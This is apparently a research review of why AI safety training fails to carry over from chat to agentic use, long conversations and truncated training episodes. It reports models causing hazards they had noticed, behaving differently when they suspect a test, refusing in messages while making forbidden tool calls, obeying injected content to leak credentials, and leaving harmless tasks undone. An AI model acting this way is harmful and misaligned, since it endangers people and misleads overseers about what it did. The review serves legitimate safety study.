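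Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. But when it released Haiku 4.5, it chose not to publish full results from the expanded suite. In a system card passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says that the model often stated that it was being tested, and probably recognised the scenarios even when it didn't say so, because they were all variants of three basic stories. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. The problem has grown since then. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did.

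## Models that refuse in chat and comply when they act

If Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training was mostly chat, a model should handle a hazard better in conversation than when using tools. Several researchers have tested this by presenting the same model with the same hazard in both settings. They used finished models and did not vary the training, so their results show the size of the gap but not directly its cause.

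The gap between how models respond in chat and how they act as agents became known in 2024. Leading models complied surprisingly often with the harmful multi-step tasks in *AgentHarm* (2024). Kumar and colleagues built a browser agent on GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people rewrote the prompts, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) cite both studies in *Mind the GAP* as precursors to their work on tool calls.

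### SayDo: from a chat question to a robot arm

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared six models on eleven tasks for a robot arm, six set in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen. In each task, an operator gives an ordinary instruction that something in the scene makes dangerous. The operator might ask the robot to light a candle under a curtain, clear away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box, or combine two stock bottles that the laboratory's records list as bleach and hydrochloric acid. The instruction never mentions the hazard, but the model's input always includes the information that reveals it. The only safe response is to decline and tell someone. If the model declines, the operator insists up to three times, using scripted replies that add nothing about the hazard.

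Alt ran every task in six settings. In the two chat settings, the model reads a description of the scene. In one it writes what an imagined robot should do, and in the other what it will do as the robot. In the third setting, a picture replaces the description. In the fourth, the model writes a complete plan of robot commands, which nobody executes. The last two are closed loops, in which the model issues one command at a time and receives the result before choosing the next. One loop returns a text log from the robot's sensors, and the other returns camera frames from a simulated arm. Each model attempted each task ten times per setting. The table gives the share of episodes in which the model carried out the hazardous action, including after the operator insisted.

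| Model | Chat, imagined robot | Chat, as the robot | Image | Written plan | Loop, text | Loop, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 1% | 21% | 49% | 48% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 15% | 24% | 38% | 48% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 39% | 59% | 60% | 83% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1% | 4% | 10% | 7% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 11% | 21% | 31% | 28% | 23% |
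| All six | 14% | 13% | 24% | 32% | 38% | 47% |

The overall rise from 14% to 47% comes entirely from the first three models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was nearly as unsafe as Qwen3.8-27B in the simulator, but a developer who tested it only in chat would have judged it as safe as the GPT models.

The three closed models had other faults. The GPT models never gave in to the operator, but they left roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmless control tasks unfinished. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of its 220 closed-loop episodes, but it later gave in to the operator in another 54.

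Most neighbouring settings differ in one respect, so comparing them gives some idea of what matters. Telling the model that it is the robot made no measurable difference. Each later step added 7 to 11 percentage points, but Alt had only eleven tasks and could distinguish just one of these increases from chance, the one from replacing a description with a picture. This is some evidence against the view that acting itself is the problem, since the model is still only answering a question at that step.

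The candle and knife tasks suggest different explanations for when models comply. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused to light the candle in all 20 chat episodes, but agreed in nine of ten when it had a picture. It refused all ten times in the text loop, where the sensor log put the curtain 7 cm above the candle, but lit the candle every time in the simulator, where it had only camera frames. Across the six settings, it chose to light the candle in 6 of 40 episodes when it had the distance in words, all six of them written plans, and in 19 of 20 when it had only pictures. The form of the information seems to have mattered more in this task than whether the model was acting. In the knife task, whether the model was acting seems to have mattered more. Across all six models, the knife went into the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes in the four single-answer settings, including the one with a picture, and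 in 69 of 120 closed-loop episodes.

Alt also checked the models' visible reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected one and in 39% of the others. Alt writes that if this pattern is general, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in deployment, but adds that awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically and that the study cannot establish causes. In one bleach episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, guessed that it was probably expected to pour, and poured.

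The two percentages also call for caution because they pool all six settings. DeepSeek suspected a test most often in chat about an imagined robot, where it almost never did anything unsafe. Even if suspicion had no effect within any setting, Alt's counts would give rates of unsafe behavior of about 28% and 37%. Most of the apparent effect therefore reflects the settings in which the model became suspicious.

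### When the model moves the arm itself

The closed models did much worse in two other robot studies. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on five tasks. One instruction was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", with a doll lying nearby, and another was to pour ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 19% when they had to guide a simulated robot's grippers using camera images.

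Sun and colleagues then repeated the test on a physical robot with six of the models, which refused in 18% of 612 trials. The scenes were still staged, but researchers studying refusal rarely compare a simulation with real hardware, and here the simulation predicted the robot results well. It was less accurate when the models set the angles of the robot's joints, where they refused 31% of the time in simulation and 41% on the real robot.

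In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a low-cost physical arm and told it to put a knife in a toy basket, chocolate on a cat's platter, or vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover also showed the model the camera frames from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, but agreed to all 15 harmless control instructions.

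Yet GPT-6 Astra did nothing unsafe in 100 simulator episodes of SayDo, which included a knife task adapted from Grover's. The interfaces may explain the difference. In SayDo, the model calls whole skills such as "pick" and "pour", can speak to the operator and can stop at any time. In Grover's loop, the model had to choose the next joint positions on every call and could exit only if the goal was unachievable. It may have complied because working out the movements took up its attention, or because it had no obvious way to refuse. The tasks and instructions also differed, and nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the good SayDo results for closed models can't yet be assumed to apply to other ways of controlling a robot.

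### Agents that work with software

Most agents today handle files and messages, so they can refuse a request and still take a harmful action in the same episode. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models simulated databases and requests for data they were not supposed to access, then scored their tool calls and final messages separately. Even when told to check that each action was authorised, the models made a forbidden call but refused in the final message in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call. Some models may have looked up the data before realising they should not share it, which is a less serious fault than ignoring their own refusal. Either way, a developer who read only the messages would miss the call.

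A scaffold alone does not necessarily make a model less safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran six models through question-and-answer tests of traits such as bias and sycophancy, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, but it also removed the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions before passing them to the model. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers alone changed scores by about 5 to 20 points.

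These tests involve no harmful actions, so they do not contradict the robot studies, but they show that a change of format or scoring method can look like a change in safety. SayDo has this weakness because a language model judged the single answers, while a program read the closed-loop results from the simulator or its records.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, studied a different threat, in which an attacker hides harmful content in material the agent reads during ordinary work. Their 120 cases cover five professions, and the planted content appears in a workspace instruction file, an email or a web page. In 2,520 sandboxed trials, they tested five models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to a user's files and email, and one of the models in two other scaffolds. In OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75%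 against GPT-5.1. Moving Sonnet 4.6 to another scaffold raised the attack success rate to as much as 48.6%. In OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

Wei and colleagues conclude that models that refuse harmful requests in chat comply with them when acting as agents, but they report no results for the same cases in chat. It is also unclear what a fair chat version would be, because the user never asks for anything harmful and the agent has to recognise that someone else has. The researchers refined the attacks until they worked on leading models, so the success rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

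Anthropic found a gap more like the one in the robot studies. In a small pilot described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an AI auditor gave the model a sandboxed desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet, which the model operated through a graphical interface. The model engaged in some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case it used an Excel spreadsheet to write detailed instructions for producing mustard gas. In another it worked on the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a criminal gang. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model misbehaved. It infers that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in graphical interfaces, and says that Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

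The mustard gas case involved writing text in a spreadsheet, which differs little from writing it in chat, so the harmful content should have been just as easy to recognise. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a later Anthropic report saying that the models supported such efforts "knowingly", though "in small ways". Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested, but this overall result does not show that the gap between chat and graphical interfaces has closed.

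### A persona that fades in a tool loop

Outsiders rarely know what safety training a commercial model has had. The LessWrong post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* (May 2026) avoids this problem by using three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, whose training methods are published. Other researchers had trained the models to adopt sarcastic, poetic, loving and other personas, and had built a classifier that identifies the persona from a model's writing. The training data were all in chat format.

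The post describes a test in which the models did tasks in a simulated tool loop that ended with sending an email. On chat answers, the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the model, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.09. On the emails, it scored between 0.29 and 0.55. Emails from the untrained models scored close to chance, so the personas were weaker in the trained models' emails but still present.

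The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it may be worse at classifying emails. In a follow-up, the author removed the tools and asked the models only to draft an email. Most of the drop came from the tool loop, and some from the email format. A loss of sarcasm is not a safety failure, and larger models may hold a persona better. But these models had no hazard to overlook, so their behaviour changed for some other reason.

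### What could explain the gap

Safety training in chat may not transfer to action. But harm could also be harder to notice during a task, or the model could lack a skill it needs to act safely.

Some models clearly noticed the hazard and went ahead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the chlorine gas from its two bottles "a genuine hazard", but poured anyway and planned to mention the gas in its final report. Sun and colleagues gave their models the same list of objects in text and in the control loop of a simulated robot. The models refused to put a lithium power bank in water in 68 of 70 text samples and in none of the robot trials. When given that list in text, GPT-5.6 Sol refused every time to stab the doll. As an agent, it described the doll as "the non-bread target" and attempted the stab in every trial.

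Other episodes look more like a failure to notice. Harm came up in only 3 of the 464 calls that GPT-6 Astra made while controlling Grover's arm. In SayDo, the unsafe rate for the three open models rose from 30% in the single-answer settings to 72% in the closed loops. By Alt's counts, more than half of that increase came from episodes in which the model gave no sign of noticing the hazard, and only about a quarter came from episodes in which it had flagged it. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier could read a whole single answer but only the part of a closed-loop episode before the unsafe command. Alt argues that the failures were mostly not failures of perception, because the models flagged the hazard in 73% of unsafe episodes. That is true of the unsafe episodes as a whole but misleading about the increase.

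A model can fail to notice a hazard because its training did not transfer. Grover's model could name every hazard when asked, and it reasoned for about as long before its first movement as before answering the question in text, but it did not apply what it knew when it acted. Training in chat may teach a model to check requests for harm only when they arrive in a chat. But when only pictures showed the candle and the curtain, the model had to judge the distance between them, so a better habit of checking might not have been enough.

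An agent can look safer than it is because it lacks skill or avoids using tools. In 11 of Grover's 15 attempts, the model failed because it could not control the arm. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call 80% of the time, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but mostly because it often used no tools at all. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models behaved safely only 11% to 24% of the time.

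Lack of skill could also make an agent less safe, if controlling the robot leaves it less able to think about consequences. The open models in SayDo completed about 90% of the harmless closed-loop tasks, so they could generally do the work, but they may have been worse than the closed models at watching for hazards while working. Alt suggests instead that the closed models' developers include more agent work in their safety training, but outsiders cannot check this.

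A better test would pause the control loop just before the hazardous command and copy the model's entire history. One copy would continue as normal, while the other would first answer a neutral question about what the next command will cause. Grover's question was less neutral, because asking a model whether it would carry out an instruction prompts it to look for a reason not to. If the questioned copy describes the harm and the other copy causes it, the information was available and the model did not act on it. SayDo already includes versions of each task with no hazard and versions with a safe way to finish, which would show whether the model has the necessary skill.

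Testing whether safety training in chat failed to transfer requires training copies of a model in different ways. One copy would learn to handle hazards in chat, a second would learn the same decisions in a control loop, and a third would practise in the loop without hazards. All three would then face new hazards in the loop. If the second copy does best, and all three are equally good at naming the hazards when asked, the chat training did not transfer. If the third copy does as well as the second, the problem was a lack of skill in the loop. If the second copy is also better at naming hazards, the model had partly been failing to recognise them.

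## Short conversations in training, long ones in use

In most safety training, a harmful request arrives in the first message and the episode ends with the model's reply. Conversations in use can run to hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Such evidence from deployment is rare. But OpenAI gave no failure rates, and its long conversations probably differed from the short ones in more than length, since a user who keeps returning to suicide is in a different situation from one who mentions it once.

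### Why safety data is short

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five earlier safety datasets for models that handle images and text. Two of them, with about 131,000 examples in total, contain only single exchanges. The other three average four turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply.

Long conversations cost more to produce and judge than short ones. Recorded ones also go out of date, because each user message responds to the model's last reply, which a newly trained model might never have given. A developer can avoid this by generating new conversations during training, but then a person or another model has to play the user at every turn. This section is about the conversation history missing from short episodes, though shortening an episode can also hide its consequences from the judge.

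### What a longer context changes

A language model uses its context through attention, a calculation that gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to one, so every added token competes with the rest. Suppose an instruction's score is higher by $\delta$ than that of each of $n$ other tokens. Its weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n}$$

If $e^{\delta}$ is 1,000, the instruction gets half the weight among 1,000 other tokens and about 0.5% among 200,000. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and can learn to focus more sharply, so the instruction may still influence the output. But if safety-relevant instructions appeared only in short contexts during training, there was little pressure on the model to learn that sharper focus.

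A model also continues text in a way that fits what came before, so a partial concession in its tenth reply makes a fuller one in the eleventh more likely. Meanwhile, the original instructions are further back in the conversation with each turn. In tests with *SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about images, models gave more harmful responses in longer dialogues, and reminding them of the safety policy during the conversation helped.

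Long conversations would be riskier even without these effects, because they contain more opportunities to fail. If a model has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe reply at every turn, the chance of at least one is 18% over ten turns and 64% over fifty. The experiments below mostly measure whether the risk of each reply changes.

### Adding history without pressure

The simplest way to test the effect of length is to add text the request doesn't need. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail*, using the harmful multi-step tasks in AgentHarm. They chose the versions with the most detailed instructions, so that agents would not fail for lack of skill, and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. They also gave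 the agents harmless tasks to see whether the agents could still do the work with padding.

Adding random tokens as padding after the task affected the four models differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. Its refusal rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then much more often as the padding approached the model's maximum context length.

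Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety here. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on the harmless tasks, and its score on the harmful ones collapsed too. It refused less often but also stopped completing the work, so fewer refusals did not lead to more harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals, and a model that has lost track of its task might well decline it. Padding before the task did less damage than padding after it, perhaps because the instructions were then closer to the work. The experiment isolates the effect of length fairly well, but it mainly shows a loss of capability.

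Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, lengthened the conversations with ordinary tasks instead of padding. They wrote 400 harmful requests for agents with tools, covering fraud, privacy violations, unauthorised access and social engineering. The requests were spread across 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account or an email inbox. Before each request, the agent completed 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 harmless tasks with the same tools. An AI judge then decided whether the agent had carried out the harmful request or tried to.

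All seven open models were safer after twenty ordinary tasks than at the start of a session. Llama 3.1 8B behaved safely in 6% of cases when the harmful request came first, 39% after one ordinary task and 58% after twenty. Gemma 4 26B, the safest model, improved from 83% to 92%. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt raised safety rates at every point tested, but they were still lower at the start. On AgentHarm, twenty ordinary tasks also raised the safety rate, by 23 points on average. Many standard tests present a harmful task at the start of a session, so they may underestimate how safely these agents behave after harmless work.

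### What the swapped responses show

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote the history. In some versions, they kept the user's ordinary requests but replaced the agent's responses with a short agreeable sentence such as "Sure, I can help", with random text, or with nothing. In others, they kept the real responses and replaced the requests. The table gives the change in safety rate, in percentage points, between no history and a history of twenty tasks.

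| History before the harmful request | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 4B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests and responses | +38 | +14 | +13 | +9 |
| Real requests, agreeable responses | +61 | +17 | +14 | +7 |
| Real requests, random responses | +56 | +23 | +19 | +11 |
| Real requests, empty responses | +51 | +6 | +13 | +6 |
| Random requests, real responses | +2 | +20 | +8 | +2 |
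| Empty requests, real responses | +24 | +13 | +6 | 0 |
| Random text on both sides | +12 | +24 | +12 | +2 |
| Nothing on either side | +33 | +12 | +2 | 0 |

The models became safer after a history full of "Sure, I can help", and Llama 3.3 70B improved more than it did after real work. This is good evidence against the idea that any history of saying yes makes models less likely to refuse, because models that were simply continuing a pattern of compliance should have become less safe.

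Some of the improvement with substitute responses comes from agents calling tools less, which makes them look safer. A history in which the agent answers without calling tools can teach it to stop calling them. After the agreeable responses, Qwen3 30B's score on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 88% to 65%. Llama 3.3 70B lost only two points on that test, so reduced tool use explains little of its 61-point gain. With real responses, no model lost more than four points on either of the two tests of tool use, so the original finding still holds.

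Sun and colleagues conclude that the ordinary requests are the main cause. On average across all seven models, adding only the requests to an empty history raised safety by 17 points, and adding only the responses raised it by 8. They suggest that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that is more cautious. This explanation fits the average better than it fits the individual models. Qwen3.5 9B gained more from random text on both sides than from real work, and Llama 3.3 70B got most of its usual improvement from twenty empty turns. Empty turns reduced Qwen3 30B's safety by 10 points.

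The researchers also drew a boundary between the models' internal states that preceded safe behaviour and those that preceded unsafe behaviour. As the history grew, the states for the same requests moved towards the safe side. Some movement like this is expected when models behave more safely, and it does not show what caused the change.

### Adding pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a simulated user keeps pursuing one harmful goal, whereas the padding and ordinary tasks weren't meant to wear the model down. The researchers tested three open models with two opening requests, one for specialist medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the model being tested played the user, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

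For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every message and followed all the branches, which gave 2,048 paths per tree. They built ten trees for each model and request. Following every branch becomes impossible in longer conversations, so they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request and followed each to its 51st reply. The paper calls the ends of the short and long conversations depth 11 and depth 101 because it counts the user's messages too. The table gives the share of replies the classifier labeled safe.

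| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each rate is for replies at a given point in the conversation, so the decline is not just due to more chances to fail. Most of it happened within six replies, when the conversation was still short for a modern context window, which is evidence against a purely mechanical effect of length.

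The classifier often rated the user's later messages as safer than the earlier ones, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this to suggest that the accumulated history matters, including the model's own earlier concessions. They also suggest uneven attention to long contexts as a possible cause, but their experiment does not separate the two explanations. A user can still pursue the original goal through an innocent-looking follow-up, and the classifier's ratings may depend on what came earlier in the conversation. The experiment also used only two opening requests, which is too few to estimate how common the problem is.

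This study and the one on ordinary tasks both tested Gemma 4 26B, which helps reconcile their results. The model became safer after twenty ordinary tasks and much less safe under persistent pressure. The two histories had similar numbers of messages, since twenty tasks, each with a request, a tool call, a result and a final response, make about 80. The settings, requests and judges differed, but the comparison makes it unlikely that a long history alone would undermine this model's safety training. The content of the history and the user's persistence probably matter more.

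With the same distinction, the idea of precedent may still hold. Agreeing to check a bank balance does not commit a model to fraud, but giving general information about a weapon makes it easier for the user to ask for the next detail. Testing this would require three conversations of equal length, ending in the same harmful request. In the first, the user would talk about something else. In the second, the user would keep pressing and the model would keep refusing. The third would match the second, except that the experimenter would replace some of the refusals with partial concessions. Comparing the first two would show the effect of pressure, and comparing the last two would show the effect of precedent.

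### Does longer safety training help?

The experiments so far vary the length of the test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, approach the training side mathematically, by asking when training on single exchanges should protect a longer conversation. They prove that a low training loss guarantees nothing on its own, since two models can have the same loss on the training prompts while one is unsafe at every turn of a conversation and the other at none. A guarantee needs an assumption about how much history changes the model's behaviour. Their bound on the expected number of unsafe replies in $T$ turns is

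$$R_T \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L$$

Here $B$ is the risk the model would have posed in the same conversations before safety training. A share $\rho$ of that risk lies in situations with the same harmful intent as some training example. On those examples, training made unsafe continuations at least $e^{\Delta}$ times less likely. The conversation history can change their probability by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. $L$ is any risk that training added elsewhere.

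Suppose training makes unsafe continuations ten times less likely, history can change their probability by a factor of two, and the training examples cover 80% of the risk. With $L = 0$, the bound is 52% of $B$. If history can change the probability by a factor of four instead, the bound exceeds $B$ and guarantees no improvement. Large changes are realistic. In the medical conversations above, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of unsafe replies rose sevenfold, from 10% to 72%, although the bound concerns individual tokens, not whole replies.

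Li and colleagues also designed a training method that focuses on the parts of an answer most closely tied to refusal. Although it used only single exchanges, it reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on five models to 29%, compared with 53% for earlier methods. Better short episodes can therefore improve behaviour in longer conversations, but this result does not show whether longer episodes would have worked better still.

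At least two studies vary the length of the safety training examples, and in both the longer examples worked better. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a controlled comparison. The researchers built a dataset of 17,000 safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a long context, a question and a safe answer. They also made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long contexts. They fine-tuned two models on each version, mixed equally with general long-context data, and tested them on about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. They also tried two ordinary short safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, in the same mixture.

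| Safety data added | Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers | Qwen2.5 7B, safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| LongSafety, short version | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| LongSafety, full version | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Training on short safety data plus general long-context data produced nearly two thirds of the full version's improvement in both models, though Huang and colleagues emphasise that it did not match it. The short version also did much better than the ordinary datasets, which were short too, so covering the right decisions seems to have mattered at least as much as length. The advice data that reduced blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4 worked in a similar way.

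Length alone may not explain even the remaining difference of four to five points. In some examples the harmful material is in the long context, so removing the context also removes the hazard the model should notice. The test also has the model pick an answer instead of writing one. The long examples had a larger advantage on short jailbreak prompts, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.8 after training on the short version and 33.7 after the full one, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 14.7 and 35.7.

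Hu and colleagues varied the number of turns instead of the amount of text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that handles images and text, on either single exchanges or conversations of up to ten turns, then tested it in multi-turn conversations with a strict pass mark. Before this training, the model scored 12.6% for safety. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 21.8% with single exchanges and 41.6% with conversations. Adding reinforcement learning in each format raised the score to 55.5% with conversations but lowered it to 17.1% with single exchanges.

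We would expect that fall if single exchanges were below the fidelity threshold for this behaviour. But it is only weak evidence, because the score stayed above the untrained model's and did not fall on the one set of test conversations with separately reported figures. The version trained on conversations also had an advantage unrelated to length, because the same process generated its training conversations and the test.

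A narrower result is more favourable to short episodes. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models to refuse harmful requests followed by 20 tokens of text optimised to break their safety training. This reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 such tokens by at least 30%. But these attacks don't involve a conversation, so the models faced no precedent from earlier turns and no persistent user.

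### Skills carry over more easily

Training on short examples has done less damage to long-context capabilities. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta found that supervised fine-tuning on short examples alone harmed the models' ability to use long contexts, but that mixing in 0.1% of long examples prevented this. Preference training on short examples alone did no harm, provided the fine-tuned model was already good with long contexts. Meta suspected this was because preference training involved fewer updates.

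*TurnWise* (2026) shows a similar difference between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The researchers cut training conversations to at most one, two, four or eight turns and measured the quality of multi-turn chat. With supervised fine-tuning, the score rose from 16.9 with one turn to 20.7 with two, and longer conversations added almost nothing. With preference training, the score stayed between 38.1 and 39.3 at every length.

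Later work uses a model's answers on short contexts to train it on long ones. In *LongPO* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues had a model answer the same question twice, once from a short passage and once from the long document containing that passage. They then gave the model the whole document and trained it to prefer the answer it had given from the passage. Judging the answers this way takes little work, but the model still trains on long inputs.

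These results are about keeping or extending a skill. A user who asks about a long document usually wants the model to succeed, while a user who presses for a harmful answer is trying to get it to act against its training. Meta's finding therefore gives little reason to expect that a model that learned to refuse in one exchange will still refuse after fifty.

OpenAI has since reported progress on long conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations. It based these on real situations and chose ones likely to cause failures. It did not say how much of the improvement came from longer training episodes.

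According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs as agents, and training one of them to remember better kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI published no figures for this. If the effect is large, part of what looks like a loss of restraint in long runs is the model forgetting its instructions. A developer could train it to remember them better by using harmless instructions and automatically checking whether it still follows them.

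## Judging an episode before its consequences arrive

Shortening an episode can remove history, which can stop a model from applying good behaviour it has already learned. It can also remove the consequences of the model's actions, and training can then reward bad behaviour.

### How a cutoff reverses a reward

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. A careful method earns 8 points. A quick method skips the backup and earns 10, but it carries a 50% chance of a failure at step 60 that costs 20 points. A judge who stops at step 20 sees 10 points against 8 and prefers the quick method. Over the whole episode, the quick method is worth on average

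$$10 - 0.5 \times 20 = 0,$$

while the careful one is still worth 8. The reward at step 20 is misleading, so more training on it makes the agent more likely to skip the backup.

A much smaller risk is enough to reverse the ranking. If the chance of failure is $p$, the quick method is worth $10 - 20p$, which equals 8 when $p$ is 10%. Below 10%, the quick method is better and the early judge is right. Just above 10%, the judge is wrong but the loss is small. It is 0.4 points per episode at 12%, compared with 8 points at 50%.

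Moving the cutoff from step 20 to step 59 almost triples the length of the episode but doesn't change the ranking, while moving it to step 60 corrects the ranking. The timing of real failures varies more, so suppose instead that the failure, if it comes, is equally likely at any step from 1 to 100. Let $F(H)$ be the share of failures that have happened by the cutoff $H$. At a 50% risk, the judge values the quick method at $10 - 10F(H)$, which drops below 8 once $F(H)$ exceeds 0.2. A cutoff just after step 20 is then late enough, even though the judge still misses nearly 80% of the failures. At a 12% risk, the judge would have to wait until after step 83. The useful cutoff therefore depends on how late the harm tends to appear and how close the two methods are in value, neither of which is considered when the length is chosen to fit a computing budget.

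A discount factor can hide a late harm even when the episode runs to its end. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a loss at step 60 counts for about 5% of its size. If the rewards of 10 and 8 arrive at the start, the expected loss of 10 shrinks to about half a point, and the quick method again scores higher.

Waiting for the whole episode to finish takes time and makes the score harder to learn from. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 papers on agents and long tasks and concluded that a single reward at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. One score after several hundred actions gives little idea of which actions led to it. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep episodes short and look for another way to inform the judge.

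### Why two-second clips worked for simple movement

People have judged behaviour in short pieces since the method began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which were collected in less than an hour.

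A clip shows nearly everything needed to judge simple movement. The true rewards in the robot tasks depended on positions, distances and speeds, which a viewer can see. The original tasks also penalised large torques (turning forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because viewers can't see torque.

The robot was also trained to do well over its whole run, even though the comparisons used only short clips. A reward model learned from the comparisons to score each moment, and the training algorithm maximised the sum of those scores over the run. If the robot fell over after 40 seconds, some clips could show the fall and the run would lose points for it, whereas a truncated episode would end before the fall.

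The method did worse when a clip made little sense without its context. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on human ratings never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, so the researchers looked for the shortest clips that viewers could follow without extra time to work out the situation. This was a practical choice. *SP3O* (2026), a later paper on learning from such comparisons, notes that nobody has given a theoretical justification for preferring clips to whole trajectories.

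Advice is harder to judge from clips than movement is. If a chatbot recommends the wrong television, the customer finds out at home, so no clip of the conversation shows the mistake.

### Rating a shop assistant before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), using chatbots that advise customers. In the main experiment, a customer chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot has a table of the products' prices and features, with some entries marked as not specified. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but cannot see the features.

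The researchers used a score they call true utility to measure how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

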